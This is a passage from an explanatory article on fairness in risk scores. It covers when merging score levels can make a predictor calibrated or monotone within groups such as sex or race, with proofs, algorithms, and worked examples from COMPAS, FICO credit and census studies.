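1. It lists the cells that end at level $r$ and in which all groups have the same outcome rate.
2. For each of these cells that starts above level 1, it looks up the stored partition of the levels below. If there is none, the cell is useless.
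3. Of the remaining combinations, it keeps the one with the most cells.
4. If no combination remains, it checks whether levels 1 to $r$ can form a single cell.

The table shows the four rounds for the example. The two numbers after each cell are the outcome rates in L and in H.

| $r$ | Cells that end at level $r$ | Stored partition of levels 1 to $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1}: 0.10, 0.15 | none |
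| 2 | {2}: 0.30, 0.35; {1,2}: 0.25, 0.25 | {1,2} |
| 3 | {3}: 0.50, 0.55; {2,3}: 0.35, 0.45; {1,2,3}: 0.30, 0.35 | none |
| 4 | {4}: 0.70, 0.75; {3,4}: 0.65, 0.65; {2,3,4}: 0.50, 0.55; {1,2,3,4}: 0.45, 0.45 | {1,2}, {3,4} |

In the first round, level 1 fails on its own. In the second, level 2 also fails on its own, but levels 1 and 2 match as one cell. All three candidates fail in the third round, so no calibrated partition ends at level 3. In the last round, the cell {3,4} matches, and the algorithm combines it with the stored partition of levels 1 and 2 to get two cells, {1,2} and {3,4}. The single cell {1,2,3,4} also matches but is coarser. If the last round had stored nothing, no calibrated contiguous partition would exist.

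With $n$ levels there are $n(n+1)/2$ candidate cells, and the algorithm compares the rates of every group in each cell, so its running time is proportional to $n^2$ times the number of groups. For 100 levels and two groups, that is about 10,000 rate calculations, which a computer does in an instant. Partitions that only keep people in the right order within each group take longer to find, on the order of $n^3$, because this requires comparing neighbouring cells.

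The problem is much harder when levels that aren't neighbours can also be merged. Okati and colleagues remark in a footnote that it is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. They don't write out the proof, but a special case shows the difficulty. Suppose all levels have the same number of people, half from each group. The composition effect is then always zero, and a cell is calibrated exactly when the gaps at its levels add up to zero.

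Suppose the gaps at five levels are +3, +5, +8, −8 and −8 percentage points. The best partition puts +3, +5 and −8 in one cell and +8 and −8 in the other. Finding it requires dividing 3, 5 and 8 into two sets with the same sum. For long lists of numbers, this is the partition problem, a standard NP-hard problem. Preserving ranks was already a reason to require contiguous cells, and the requirement also makes the best partition of that kind easy to find.

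### What merging costs

The merged predictor in the example is calibrated within groups only because errors offset one another inside each cell. Before the merge, the scores were between 1.7 and 3.3 percentage points away from each group's outcome rate at each level. After it, they are between 5 and 15 points away. For instance, members of L at level 1 have an outcome rate of 0.10, and their score has gone from 0.133 to 0.25. The original scores were miscalibrated within groups because members of L have the outcome less often than members of H at each of the four levels. That is still true after the merge, but someone who sees only the merged score cannot tell.

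Merging scores makes predictions less accurate. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that when a cell merges several calibrated scores, the extra squared-error loss from grouping different people together equals the variance of those scores within the cell. This variance is 0.008 in each of the two merged cells. The mean squared error therefore rises from 0.199 to 0.2075, compared with 0.2475 for a predictor that gives everyone 0.45. The two-score version keeps about 83% of the original's advantage over this constant predictor. An employer who wants 234 qualified people on a shortlist would need to list 360 people instead of 325.

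That loss is small, but in other cases every score has to be merged into one. Okati and colleagues note that the best calibrated partition can have a single cell even when the original score ranks people correctly within every group across all $n$ levels. They give no numerical example, but one is easy to construct. Take a predictor with ten scores, 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, and equal numbers of people from L and H at each. At the lower nine levels, L's outcome rate is half a percentage point below the score and H's is half a point above. At the top level, L's rate is 99.5%, which is 4.5 points above the score, and H's is 4.5 points below it.

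This predictor is excellent by most standards. But with equal numbers everywhere, a cell is calibrated only if its gaps cancel, and cancelling the large gap takes all nine small ones. The only calibrated partition therefore gives everyone a score of 0.50. Merging can remove errors of half a point for most people only by discarding all the information in the predictor's scores.

Few users would insist on exact equality if it left them with only one score. If the score may be off by up to half a percentage point within each group, the lower five levels can stay as they are. Only the upper five have to merge, into a cell with a score of 0.75 and group rates of 75.5% and 74.5%. This leaves six scores.

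We need a tolerance with real data because two groups' rates are hardly ever exactly equal. If the four-level example had 110 members of L at level 1 instead of 100, L's rate in the lower cell would be 24.6%, while H's would still be 25%. No partition would then be exactly calibrated, though the difference would hardly matter.

Okati and colleagues ran into this problem with US Census data on about 3.2 million people. They trained a model on 100,000 of them to predict who was employed, used another 50,000 to calibrate it, and defined groups in turn by citizenship, race, gender and disability. In most of the experiments no calibrated partition existed, so they searched for the smallest tolerance at which Algorithm 3 returned one. This tolerance stayed about the same however many levels the model had, and it was larger when the groups' outcome rates differed more. Even with this tolerance,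 the resulting predictors had far fewer scores than the originals and led to longer shortlists.

However, the experiments probably overstate the loss. The smallest workable tolerance leaves the algorithm few partitions to choose from, and a slightly larger one might have kept many levels from being merged, as it does in the ten-score example. A user who knows in advance what error is acceptable should start with that as the tolerance and see how many cells remain.

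### Merging can destroy calibration within groups

The composition effect can also create a gap where there was none. For example, a predictor with two scores, 0.2 and 0.8, might be calibrated within two groups, A and D. Group A has 100 members with a score of 0.2 and 300 with a score of 0.8, while group D has 300 with a score of 0.2 and 100 with a score of 0.8. Merging the two levels gives everyone a score of 0.5, but the outcome rate is 0.65 for A and 0.35 for D. The rate effect is zero, and the gap of 30 percentage points is due entirely to how differently the groups are spread across the two original scores.

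Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that, under a condition that describes many disadvantaged groups, combining applicants with different features into one cell without regard to group always gives the disadvantaged group the lower average productivity. In their model, applicants with the same features are equally productive whichever group they belong to, but the disadvantaged group's share falls steadily as productivity rises. The result holds for any finite list of possible features, so it applies directly to the levels of a score.

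The merged score also gives decision-makers a reason to look at group membership. In the example, group membership says nothing about an applicant whose original score is known. Once the scores merge, it becomes the only useful information left. Suppose an employer hires 100 of the 800 people:

| How the employer chooses | Expected number qualified | Expected number from D |
|---|---|---|
| At random, since all merged scores are equal | 50 | 50 |
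| By merged score and group, taking only A | 65 | 0 |
| By original score | 80 | 25 |
| Members of D with the higher original score first | 80 | 100 |

Moving from the first row to the second makes the employer better off and group D worse off. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that this happens with every such merge in their model. They also prove that some other rule, like the one in the last row, improves on the merged score in both quality and the number of people hired from D. That rule also uses group membership, but in D's favour.

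Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare their result to the effects of "ban-the-box" policies, which stop employers from asking whether applicants have a criminal record. In a large field experiment, Agan and Starr found that racial disparities in callbacks grew after these policies took effect. One of the main interpretations is that employers who could no longer see an applicant's record relied more on race. The parallel is loose, since the model describes employers' incentives and the experiment recorded only whom they called.

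### Decisions are merges too

A decision with two outcomes also merges scores. An employer who accepts everyone with a score of 0.6 or more sorts all the levels into two cells, accepted and rejected. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) shows that if the scores are calibrated within groups, the fraction of a group's accepted members who are qualified equals their average score. With a single threshold, this fraction is therefore the same across groups only if their accepted members have the same average score.

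Their counterexample has two groups and ten scores. The first group has the same number of people at each score, while in the second the number is proportional to the score. Suppose the scores are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and people who score 0.6 or more are accepted. Then 80% of the accepted members of the first group are qualified, compared with 82.5% in the second. Among the rejected, 30% of the first group and 36.7% of the second are qualified. For these groups, the rates among the accepted are equal only if the threshold is set to accept only people with the top score.

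One remedy from Canetti and colleagues is to postpone some decisions and pass those people to another process, such as a more thorough review. Using two thresholds for each group and postponing decisions for scores between them can equalise both rates among the people who do get a decision. But this doesn't ensure that the other process treats the remaining people fairly.

Benger and Ligett solve the problem without postponing any decisions. They look for the most accurate decision rule that satisfies sufficiency, which means that the qualified fraction of accepted people is the same in every group, and so is the qualified fraction of rejected people. The rule may depend on a person's group and may involve chance. They first work out what is possible in a single group. If a rule accepts a given fraction of the group, accepting the highest-scoring people first makes the qualified fraction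 as high as possible among the accepted and as low as possible among the rejected. Replacing some of these decisions with a lottery that accepts the same fraction moves both qualified fractions towards the group's base rate.

In the first group of the counterexample, the base rate is 55% and the threshold accepts half the members. If a lottery makes one fifth of the decisions, the qualified fraction falls from 80% to 75% among the accepted and rises from 30% to 35% among the rejected. Benger and Ligett vary the fraction accepted and the size of the lottery to obtain every pair of rates possible in each group. A rule satisfies sufficiency if it produces the same pair in every group, and the most accurate such rule uses a pair on the boundary of the region of pairs that are possible in all the groups. Usually, at least one group cannot reach this pair with a threshold alone, so some of that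 group's decisions have to depend on chance.

They tried the method on three data sets:

| Data | Groups | Accuracy without the constraint | Accuracy under sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit scores | White and Black borrowers | 88.2% | 86.8% |
| COMPAS scores | White and Black defendants | 66.3% | 65.6% |
| Income in California | Men and women | 81.9% | 81.7% |

The income data provide the most realistic test because Benger and Ligett had to train and calibrate the scores themselves. For COMPAS, they assumed calibration within groups and gave each score from 1 to 10 its overall outcome rate. On the income data, the average gap between men and women in the outcome rate among positive predictions fell from 3.6 percentage points to 0.5.

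In the credit data, the constraint lowers accuracy only slightly, but it greatly reduces the share of Black borrowers who get a favourable prediction. Without the constraint, 91% of the white borrowers whom the rule predicts will repay do so, compared with 79% of the Black borrowers. The constrained rule brings both figures to 91%, so a favourable prediction means the same in both groups, but to do this it has to be much stricter with Black borrowers. The published rates and accuracies imply that the share of Black borrowers with a favourable prediction falls by about half, from about 32% to 15%, while the share of white borrowers falls only from 79% to 77%.

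The COMPAS rule also treats people with the same score differently. It classifies every Black defendant with a score of 5 or more as a likely reoffender. For white defendants, no threshold gives the required rates, and the closest is a score of 6 or more. If the original scores are calibrated within groups, a Black defendant and a white defendant who both score 5 are equally likely to reoffend. A decision-maker would need a good argument to justify treating them differently for the sake of labels that mean the same thing in both groups.

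Benger and Ligett's method tolerates small errors in the original calibration. If no score is off by more than $\varepsilon$ within any group, the groups' rates among accepted people differ by at most $2\varepsilon$, and so do their rates among rejected people. The number of groups is a more serious limit, because all groups must be able to reach the same pair of rates, and with many groups there may be no such pair.

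## When does no calibrated partition exist?

Algorithm 3 sometimes returns no partition. Allowing a small tolerance may fix this. But if one group has the lower outcome rate at every score, merging scores may be unable to offset the difference, and then neither more data nor a better search will help.

In the simplest case, two groups, L and H, each make up half of the people at every score level, and L's outcome rate is strictly lower than H's at every level. No contiguous partition is then calibrated within groups (Okati and colleagues, Proposition 5.4).

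### The proof

Take any cell $C$ of any partition. The proof compares the two groups' outcome rates in the cell:

$$r_{C,L} = \frac{\sum_{i \in C} w_i\, s_{i,L}\, r_{i,L}}{\sum_{i \in C} w_i\, s_{i,L}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in C} w_i\, s_{i,H}\, r_{i,L}}{\sum_{i \in C} w_i\, s_{i,H}} < \frac{\sum_{i \in C} w_i\, s_{i,H}\, r_{i,H}}{\sum_{i \in C} w_i\, s_{i,H}} = r_{C,H}$$

1. The first fraction is the definition of L's rate in the cell. The numerator counts L's members in the cell who have the outcome, and the denominator counts all of L's members there.
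2. The second fraction has H's shares in place of L's. This changes nothing, because the shares are equal at every level.
3. The third fraction has H's outcome rates in place of L's. Each of them is higher, so the fraction is higher too.
4. The third fraction is the definition of H's rate in the cell.

The cell's score is the average of the two rates, so it is too high for L and too low for H. Since $C$ could be any cell, the partition fails in every cell.

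The four-level example from the previous section shows the effect if every level has 200 members of each group and the outcome rates stay the same. Merging levels 1 and 2 then gives rates of 0.20 for L and 0.25 for H, and merging levels 3 and 4 gives 0.60 and 0.65. The gap between the groups is five percentage points, as it was before merging.

### What each assumption does

The groups' shares need not be equal, as long as they are the same at every level. If L makes up 20% of the people at every level and H 80%, then $s_{i,L}$ is always a quarter of $s_{i,H}$. The factor of one quarter cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the first fraction.

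Some condition on the shares is needed, however. Okati and colleagues introduce the proposition by saying that no calibrated partition exists if the classifier systematically undervalues one group compared with another, but this summary is too broad. In the original four-level example, L has the lower rate at every level and merging still works, because L's share alternates between a third and three fifths.

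When the share is constant, a calibrated partition exists if and only if the two groups have the same base rate. A constant share means that both groups are spread over the score levels in the same way, so they have the same average score under any partition. Calibration within groups makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so the base rates must also be equal. Conversely, if the base rates are equal, the partition that puts everyone in one cell is calibrated within groups. Proposition 5.4 is a special case, because a group with the lower rate at every level must also have the lower base rate.

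The proof still holds if the rates are equal at some levels and L's is lower at the others. Cells made up entirely of the equal levels are calibrated, but each of the other levels has to go into some cell, and that cell is not calibrated. If L's rate is higher at even one level, the proof no longer holds, and the gaps may cancel as they did in the ten-score example.

The proposition is also limited to contiguous partitions and two groups, but neither restriction is needed for the proof. The levels in a cell need not be neighbours, so giving up the ranking of applicants would not make a calibrated partition possible. With five groups, for example, no calibrated partition exists if the numbers of applicants in just two of them are in the same ratio at every level and one of the two always has the higher rate.

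Relabelling the cells doesn't help either. The proof shows that two groups in the same cell have different outcome rates, which violates sufficiency, so no single score can be calibrated for both.

The constant share is the assumption that real data are least likely to meet. It requires the two groups to have the same distribution of scores, while their outcome rates differ at every score. A predictor might come close if none of its features were related to group membership, but most features are, so a useful result has to allow the share to vary.

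### When the lower group's share falls as scores rise

Okati and colleagues do not consider varying shares. The following result is not theirs; it is worked out here from the definitions. Suppose that a predictor is calibrated overall and that both groups have members at every level. Suppose also that

- L has a lower outcome rate than H at every level, and
- L's share of the people at a level never rises with the score.

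Then L has the lower outcome rate in every cell formed from the levels, whether or not those levels are adjacent. This also holds if a lottery assigns people to cells, for instance by putting 30% of the people at level 2 and 70% of those at level 5 in one cell, as long as it gives everyone at the same level the same chance of entering that cell.

The proof compares where the two groups' members in a cell come from. Write $s_i$ for L's share at level $i$, and $q_i$ for the fraction of the people at that level who go into the cell (1 or 0 unless there is a lottery). Among L's members in the cell, the fraction who come from level $i$ is proportional to $w_i q_i s_i$. Call it $p_{i,L}$. Among H's members, the corresponding fraction $p_{i,H}$ is proportional to $w_i q_i (1-s_i)$. Divide one by the other, and both $w_i$ and $q_i$ disappear:

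$$\frac{p_{i,H}}{p_{i,L}} = K\,\frac{1-s_i}{s_i}$$

$K$ is the same for all levels in the cell. As the score rises, $s_i$ never increases, so the ratio never decreases. Each group's fractions add up to 1, so the ratio cannot be below 1 at every level. Let $k$ be the lowest level in the cell where the ratio is at least 1. The cell draws a larger fraction of L's members than of H's at each level below $k$, and at least as large a fraction of H's members as of L's at each level from $k$ upwards.

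H's members in the cell therefore come from higher levels, on the whole, and have at least as high an average original score. To check this, subtract one average from the other. The differences $p_{i,H} - p_{i,L}$ add up to zero, so subtracting the constant $a_k$ from every score leaves the total unchanged:

$$\sum_{i \in C} (p_{i,H} - p_{i,L})\,a_i = \sum_{i \in C} (p_{i,H} - p_{i,L})(a_i - a_k) \ge 0$$

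Below level $k$ both factors are negative, and from $k$ upwards neither is, so no term in the second sum is negative.

Overall calibration supplies the remaining step. At every level the score is an average of the two groups' rates, so it lies above L's rate and below H's. Hence

$$r_{C,L} = \sum_{i \in C} p_{i,L}\, r_{i,L} < \sum_{i \in C} p_{i,L}\, a_i \le \sum_{i \in C} p_{i,H}\, a_i < \sum_{i \in C} p_{i,H}\, r_{i,H} = r_{C,H}$$

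and L is lower in the cell.

Merging scores can achieve calibration in every group only if the lower group is concentrated at the higher levels of each cell. This is impossible if the lower group's share never rises as the level increases. Proposition 5.4 covers the case where that share is constant.

Benger and Ligett can use lotteries to make rates match because their lotteries depend on a person's group. A lottery that ignores the group changes only the $q_i$, which cancel. The result does not cover rules that use anything besides the score. An employer who splits the applicants at one score level by experience is using a finer predictor, with different outcome rates in the two halves.

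Many scores, including COMPAS, are not probabilities, so their labels cannot be calibrated. The proof still applies if each score level can be assigned a number that lies between the two groups' outcome rates at that level, or equals one of them, and that never falls as the score rises. The outcome rate of everyone at the level often meets both conditions. Either group's outcome rate also works if it never falls as the score rises.

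When one group's outcome rate does behave in this way, the gap in a cell is also at least as large as the smallest gap among the cell's levels. This is because the composition effect is then zero or positive, and the rate effect is an average of the gaps at those levels. Without this condition, merging can shrink the gap but never close it. Suppose L makes up 80 of 100 people at the first of two levels and 20 of 100 at the second. L's rate falls from 0.20 to 0.15 between the levels, and H's from 0.60 to 0.55. The scores still rise, from 0.28 to 0.47, because most people at the second level belong to H. The gap is 40 percentage points at each level and 37 after the levels are merged.

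The noisy test described earlier, with normally distributed ability and equal variances, satisfies both conditions at every score. Its scores are continuous, so the same argument applies with integrals in place of sums. No choice of score bands can make such a test calibrated within both groups, whatever their relative size. Merging scores can also widen the gap in outcome rates between the groups. With a reliability of 0.8 and group means half a standard deviation apart, the gap never exceeds about 9 percentage points at any single score. If an employer merges all scores above 1 into a single passing band, about 67% of the higher group's members who pass are qualified, compared with 56% of the lower group's. The gap grows to 11 points because members of the higher group who pass also tend to have higher scores.

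### COMPAS scores for women and men

The counts that Downey gives for the ProPublica data make it possible to check the two conditions in a real case.

| Rating | Women | Men | Women's share | New charge, women | New charge, men | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1–4) | 804 | 3,093 | 20.6% | 24.3% | 33.0% | 8.8 |
| High (5–10) | 591 | 2,726 | 17.8% | 51.3% | 63.5% | 12.3 |
| Everyone | 1,395 | 5,819 | 19.3% | 35.7% | 47.3% | 11.6 |

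Women have the lower rate at both levels, and a smaller share of them are at the upper level, so the result applies. With two levels, the only possible merge is to combine them, and the bottom row shows that this leaves a gap of 11.6 points. The rate effect accounts for 10.2 points of that gap and the composition effect for the other 1.4. The merge would succeed only if the composition effect were −10.2 points, which would cancel the rate effect.

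The merge fails by a wide margin. If men's ratings and the outcome rates at each level stayed the same, about 85% of women would need a high rating for the merge to work, but only 42% have one. Chance is also an implausible explanation for the gaps, each of which is about five times its standard error.

Correcting the error that Barenstein found in the data would not make the two ratings calibrated for both sexes, whether they are merged or kept apart. Of the 998 extra people, 375 had a low rating and 623 a high one. Even if all 998 were men, the case most favourable to equal rates, removing them would leave the men with a rate of 52.7% among those rated high and 36.4% overall, still above the women's 51.3% and 35.7%. If any of the 998 were women, both gaps would be wider.

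An earlier group of defendants from the same county provides a check with three risk levels. In *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument*, Blomberg, Bales and colleagues (2010) followed 5,575 people whom Broward County had scored in 2009 and then released before trial. Women had lower rearrest rates than men at low, medium and high risk over every follow-up period from one month to a year. The table gives the one-year results.

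| Risk level | People followed | Rearrested, women | Rearrested, men | Rearrested, everyone | Women's share (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1–4) | 1,523 | 11.2% | 19.5% | 18.1% | 17% |
| Medium (5–7) | 605 | 19.6% | 42.2% | 38.4% | 17% |
| High (8–10) | 390 | 51.3% | 62.1% | 61.0% | 10% |

The last column is not in their tables, but it follows from the others. The rate for everyone is the average of the women's and men's rates, weighted by each group's share, so the women's share is the men's rate minus everyone's, divided by the men's rate minus the women's. At high risk, that is (62.1 − 61.0) / (62.1 − 51.3), or about 10%.

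Three risk levels give seven possible cells, including one that combines low and high risk but omits the level between them. Women have a lower rearrest rate than men in all seven, by about 8 to 23 percentage points. In the cell that combines all three levels, the rates are about 17% for women and 32% for men.

The one-year figures are weaker evidence, because only about 40 women at high risk were followed for that long. A gap of 11 points is not much more than the standard error for so few people. At six months there were about 100 such women, and the gap was between 25.5% and 44.1%, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The evidence on women's share is less consistent, because at six and nine months the share is about a point higher at medium risk than at low risk. Rounding in the published percentages could explain that rise, and if it is real, it is far too small to offset gaps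 of 15 points or more at medium risk.

COMPAS gives ten scores, and merging them into two or three categories first could hide a partition that works. The first condition holds for the full scale, since women in the ProPublica data reoffended at a lower rate than men at each of the ten scores. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) reports that predictions are more accurate for women at low scores, where people are predicted not to reoffend, and more accurate for men at high scores, where people are predicted to reoffend. We would expect this if women reoffend less often across the scale.

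The second condition is harder to check because *Recidivism* (Downey 2018) breaks the ten scores down by race and by age but not by sex. We can get most of the answer without those counts. Under a calibrated partition, men's average score would have to exceed women's by the difference in base rates, 11.6 points. For a contiguous partition, the difference in average scores is a sum over the boundaries between cells. Each boundary contributes the jump in score there, multiplied by the amount by which the fraction of men above it exceeds the fraction of women. The jumps add up to less than 1, so at some boundary the fraction of men above it would have to exceed the fraction of women by more than 11.6 points.

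Downey gives counts for only one boundary, between scores of 4 and 5, where the excess is about 4.5 points (47% of men are above it and 42% of women). The fractions could differ more elsewhere on the scale. But the jumps surely add up to much less than 1, since neither the lowest nor the highest score is close to a certain prediction, so a calibrated contiguous partition of the ten scores would require an excess well over 11.6 points somewhere. Such a partition is therefore very unlikely, though we would need the counts by score and sex to rule it out.

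### Near misses and tolerance

Everything so far concerns exact equality, which is easily broken in finite data. The COMPAS data include 1,395 women and 5,819 men. Because these numbers have no common factor greater than 1, the outcome rates for women and men can be equal only if both are 0% or 100%. Merging everyone would therefore have failed the exact test even if the sexes had been equally likely to face a new charge. The problem can be worse within a single score level. Downey found only four people under 25 with a COMPAS score of 1, so their outcome rate could only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and it was far from the rates for the other age groups.

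So if Algorithm 3 finds no partition, we can conclude little without looking at the pattern of the gaps. If the gaps are small and go in both directions, as chance would produce, merging will nearly cancel them. But merging can't cancel them at all if they all go in one direction and the lower group's share falls as scores rise.

Okati and colleagues handle near misses with a tolerance, $\varepsilon$. A predictor is calibrated within groups up to $\varepsilon$ if, at every score, each group's outcome rate is within $\varepsilon$ of the score:

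$$|\,P(Y=1 \mid S=a, Z=z) - a\,| \le \varepsilon$$

for every score $a$ and every group $z$ with members at that score. With $\varepsilon = 0$ this is the ordinary definition.

A tolerance helps merging when gaps nearly cancel. It does nothing for merging when the groups have both a constant share and a constant gap. Suppose L makes up a share $s$ of every level, and H's rate is higher by $g$ at every level. Then the composition effect is zero in every cell and the rate effect is an average of gaps that are all equal to $g$. Whatever the partition, each cell's score is $(1-s)g$ too high for L and $s\,g$ too low for H, exactly as before the merge. The smallest tolerance that any partition can meet is the larger of these two errors:

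$$\varepsilon_{\min} = g \cdot \max(s,\, 1-s)$$

If L's share is 20% and the gap is 10 points, the original predictor is already good enough for a user who can accept an error of 8 points, and no merge will be good enough for a user who needs a smaller error.

If each group's share is the same in every cell but the gap between the groups varies, merging cells can even out the gaps. The average gap, weighted by the number of people in each cell, equals the gap between the groups' base rates, and merging cannot bring the largest gap below that average. The smallest possible tolerance is therefore the base-rate gap multiplied by the larger group's share. A predictor that gives everyone the same score always achieves this tolerance, and a finer partition does so only if the gap is the same size in every cell.

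When the share is constant, the smallest workable tolerance depends only on the base rates and group sizes. This may explain why the tolerance hardly changed with the number of score levels in the census experiments. The shares in the census data were not constant, so the explanation is approximate at best.

In the COMPAS data, insisting on the smallest tolerance would make the scores less informative. When each category's score is its overall rate, the largest error is 10.1 percentage points, for women with a high rating. Giving all 7,214 defendants a score of 45.1% reduces the largest error to 9.4 points, again for women. A search for the smallest tolerance would choose the single score for this 0.7-point reduction, even though it no longer distinguishes a 31% risk from a 61% risk.

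Most analysts who compare calibration curves judge by eye whether they are close enough. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) tested how well the Arnold NVCA, a pretrial risk score, predicted violent reoffending within two years in Kentucky. The paper judged the curves for Black and white defendants, and for men and women, close enough to count as calibrated by group. But the curve for Black defendants was consistently above the curve for white defendants, and the curve for men was consistently above the curve for women, especially at higher scores. The paper's conclusion may be reasonable for a user who can accept errors of that size. But if the group with the lower curve also makes up a smaller share of defendants as the score rises, merging score levels would not bring the curves together, and a user with a stricter tolerance would need a different remedy.

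## What can be guaranteed within each group when calibration cannot?

When no merge can make a score mean the same thing in every group, it may still be possible to guarantee that a higher score is never a bad sign within a group. Okati and colleagues call this within-group monotonicity. A predictor has it if, in each group, people with a higher score have the outcome at least as often as people with a lower score:

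$$P(Y=1 \mid S=a, Z=z) \le P(Y=1 \mid S=b, Z=z)$$

for all scores $a < b$ and every group $z$ with members at both. A predictor that is calibrated overall always meets this condition for the population as a whole, because the outcome rate at each score is the score itself. Inside a group, it can fail badly.

### How a threshold can pick the wrong people

The rates in this table come from an example by Okati and colleagues, scaled up to 200 job applicants.

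| | Applicants with a score of 0.7 | Of these, qualified | Applicants with a score of 0.8 | Of these, qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 80 | 50 (62.5%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Men | 20 | 20 (100%) | 80 | 70 (87.5%) |
| Everyone | 100 | 70 (70%) | 100 | 80 (80%) |

The score is calibrated overall. An employer who shortlists everyone above 0.75 gets 100 people, of whom 80 are qualified. But within each group, the people shortlisted are less likely to be qualified than the people rejected. Among women, 50% of those shortlisted are qualified, compared with 62.5% of those rejected. Among men, the rates are 87.5% and 100%.

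When the order reverses in every group and at every threshold, as it does here, the result is Simpson's paradox. At each score, men are qualified more often than women, and they make up 20% of the applicants with the lower score and 80% of those with the higher one. Applicants with the higher score are qualified more often overall because more of them are men, but within each sex they are qualified less often than applicants with the lower score.

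Proposition 2.1 of Okati and colleagues holds under a much weaker condition than the full paradox. If, in even one group, people at some score below the threshold are qualified more often than people at some score above it, then the threshold rejects people from that group who are more likely to be qualified than others it shortlists from the same group. This follows because a threshold rejects everyone at the lower score and accepts everyone at the higher one. The proposition compares only two score levels, so the group's shortlisted members may still be qualified more often overall than its rejected members.

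This is consistent with the result of Wang and colleagues that, with a calibrated predictor, a threshold gives the shortest list, because their result is about employers who see only the scores. An employer who also knew the applicants' sex and the rates in the table could still list 20 women and 80 men, but take all 20 women and 20 of the men from those who scored 0.7. The expected number of qualified people would rise from 80 to 85, so the misordering hurts the employer as well as the rejected applicants.

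*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* defines a similar property for decisions. A decision rule is fair within a group if everyone it accepts has a higher probability of the outcome than everyone it rejects. In the extreme violation, everyone it accepts has a lower probability than everyone it rejects. If we know only the applicants' sex and score, the threshold of 0.75 is an extreme violation for both women and men.

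### Why monotonicity is easier to achieve

Calibration within groups implies monotonicity, because if each group's outcome rate equals the score, the rate must rise whenever the score does. The converse is false, because rates can rise with the score without equaling it. The four-level example with 200 members of each group at every level has no calibrated partition, but each group's rate rises at every step, so the predictor is already monotone.

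Several of the earlier examples that fail calibration within groups still meet this weaker condition. The noisy test is monotone because expected ability rises with the score in each group. The two COMPAS ratings are also monotone, because among both women and men, defendants with a high rating face new charges more often than those with a low one.

A little algebra, which is not in the paper, shows when the order can fail. Take two scores $a < b$, and let $r_a$ and $r_b$ be a group's outcome rates at them. Then

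$$r_a - r_b = (r_a - a) + (b - r_b) - (b - a)$$

The group is out of order only if the left side is positive. This means that the lower score's underestimate of the group's rate plus the higher score's overestimate must exceed the distance between the scores. Misordering is therefore most likely when scores are close together and the group's errors are large, as they tend to be in small groups. If a predictor is calibrated within groups up to a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, scores at least $2\varepsilon$ apart are always in the right order.

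Merging can always make a predictor monotone, because giving everyone the same score meets the condition trivially. In the hiring example, no other merging works. All 200 applicants then get a score of 0.75, and an employer who picks 100 of them at random can expect 75 qualified people instead of 80. The women who scored 0.7 had ranked behind women who were less likely to be qualified, and now they are tied with them.

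A single group can force everyone to get the same score. This happens if the group's outcome rate falls at every step up the scale, because any two neighbouring cells will then be out of order for that group. It happens however small the group is and however well the predictor works for everyone else.

### Finding the finest monotone partition

As with calibration, Okati and colleagues look for the partition with the most cells. They prove that finding it is NP-hard if a cell can contain levels that are not neighbours. The proof centres on a population in which every level has the same number of people and group A makes up the same majority share of each level. Where A's outcome rate is $x$, B's is $1-x$. In any cell, A's rate is the average of its values of $x$, and B's rate is one minus that average. If we divide the levels into two cells, the cell with the higher rate for A has the lower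 rate for B. It also has the higher score, because A is the majority. B's rates are therefore out of order, falling as the score rises, unless the average of $x$ is the same in both cells.

Finding a monotone partition with two cells is therefore as hard as splitting a list of numbers into two sets with the same average, which the paper proves to be NP-complete. Finding the finest partition is at least as hard, because any monotone partition with more than two cells can be merged into one with two.

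When the two averages in the proof are equal, the two cells have the same score, so a user would see a constant predictor. These still count as two cells in the proof, so it does not show that finding the partition with the most distinct scores is hard, although that problem may well be hard too.

The problem becomes manageable if cells can contain only neighbouring levels, as they must to preserve people's ranks. The obvious method is to pool adjacent violators, which means merging two neighbouring cells that are out of order in some group and repeating until no such pair is left. Statisticians have used this method since the 1950s to fit a rising sequence to a single set of numbers, where it gives the best fit. With several groups, the method (the paper's Algorithm 1) always ends in a monotone partition, but not necessarily the finest one.

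The paper's counterexample has three levels and two groups, with the same number of people from each group at each level. With its free parameter set to 0.2, the rates are:

| Level | Score | Outcome rate in A | Outcome rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In group A the rate falls from level 1 to level 2, and in group B it falls from level 2 to level 3. Pooling from the bottom merges levels 1 and 2 first, which gives that cell a rate of 0.3 in A and 0.4 in B. Level 3 has a rate of only 0.2 in B, so the method has to merge again, and everyone ends up with a score of 0.4. But merging only levels 2 and 3 would have been enough. That cell has a rate of 0.5 in A and 0.4 in B, each higher than the same group's rate at level 1, so the scores 0.3 and 0.45 are monotone in both groups.

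The method went wrong because it repaired A's violation by merging the two levels involved, when a merge one step higher would have repaired both. Starting from the top would work here, but not in general. If we reverse the levels and replace each rate with one minus itself, pooling from the top merges all the levels into one, while pooling from the bottom finds the two cells.

Algorithm 2 avoids the problem with dynamic programming, like the algorithm for calibrated partitions. It has to store more, because whether a cell is acceptable now depends on the cell before it. For each pair of levels $l \le r$, it stores the finest monotone partition of levels 1 to $r$ whose last cell runs from $l$ to $r$:

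1. If $l = 1$, the only candidate is a single cell.
2. Otherwise, it considers every possible starting level $k$ for the previous cell, which must end at $l-1$. It keeps those for which no group's rate falls from the previous cell to the last one.
3. Among these, it takes the stored partition with the most cells and adds the last cell to it.
4. When it has reached the top level, it compares the stored partitions that cover all the levels and returns the one with the most cells.

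In the example, the stored results are as follows.

| Last cell | Previous cell | Result |
|---|---|---|
| {1}, {1,2} or {1,2,3} | none | one cell |
| {2} | {1} | A falls from 0.4 to 0.2, so nothing |
| {2,3} | {1} | both groups rise, so {1}, {2,3} |
| {3} | {1,2} | B falls from 0.4 to 0.2, so nothing |
| {3} | {2} | B falls from 0.6 to 0.2, so nothing |

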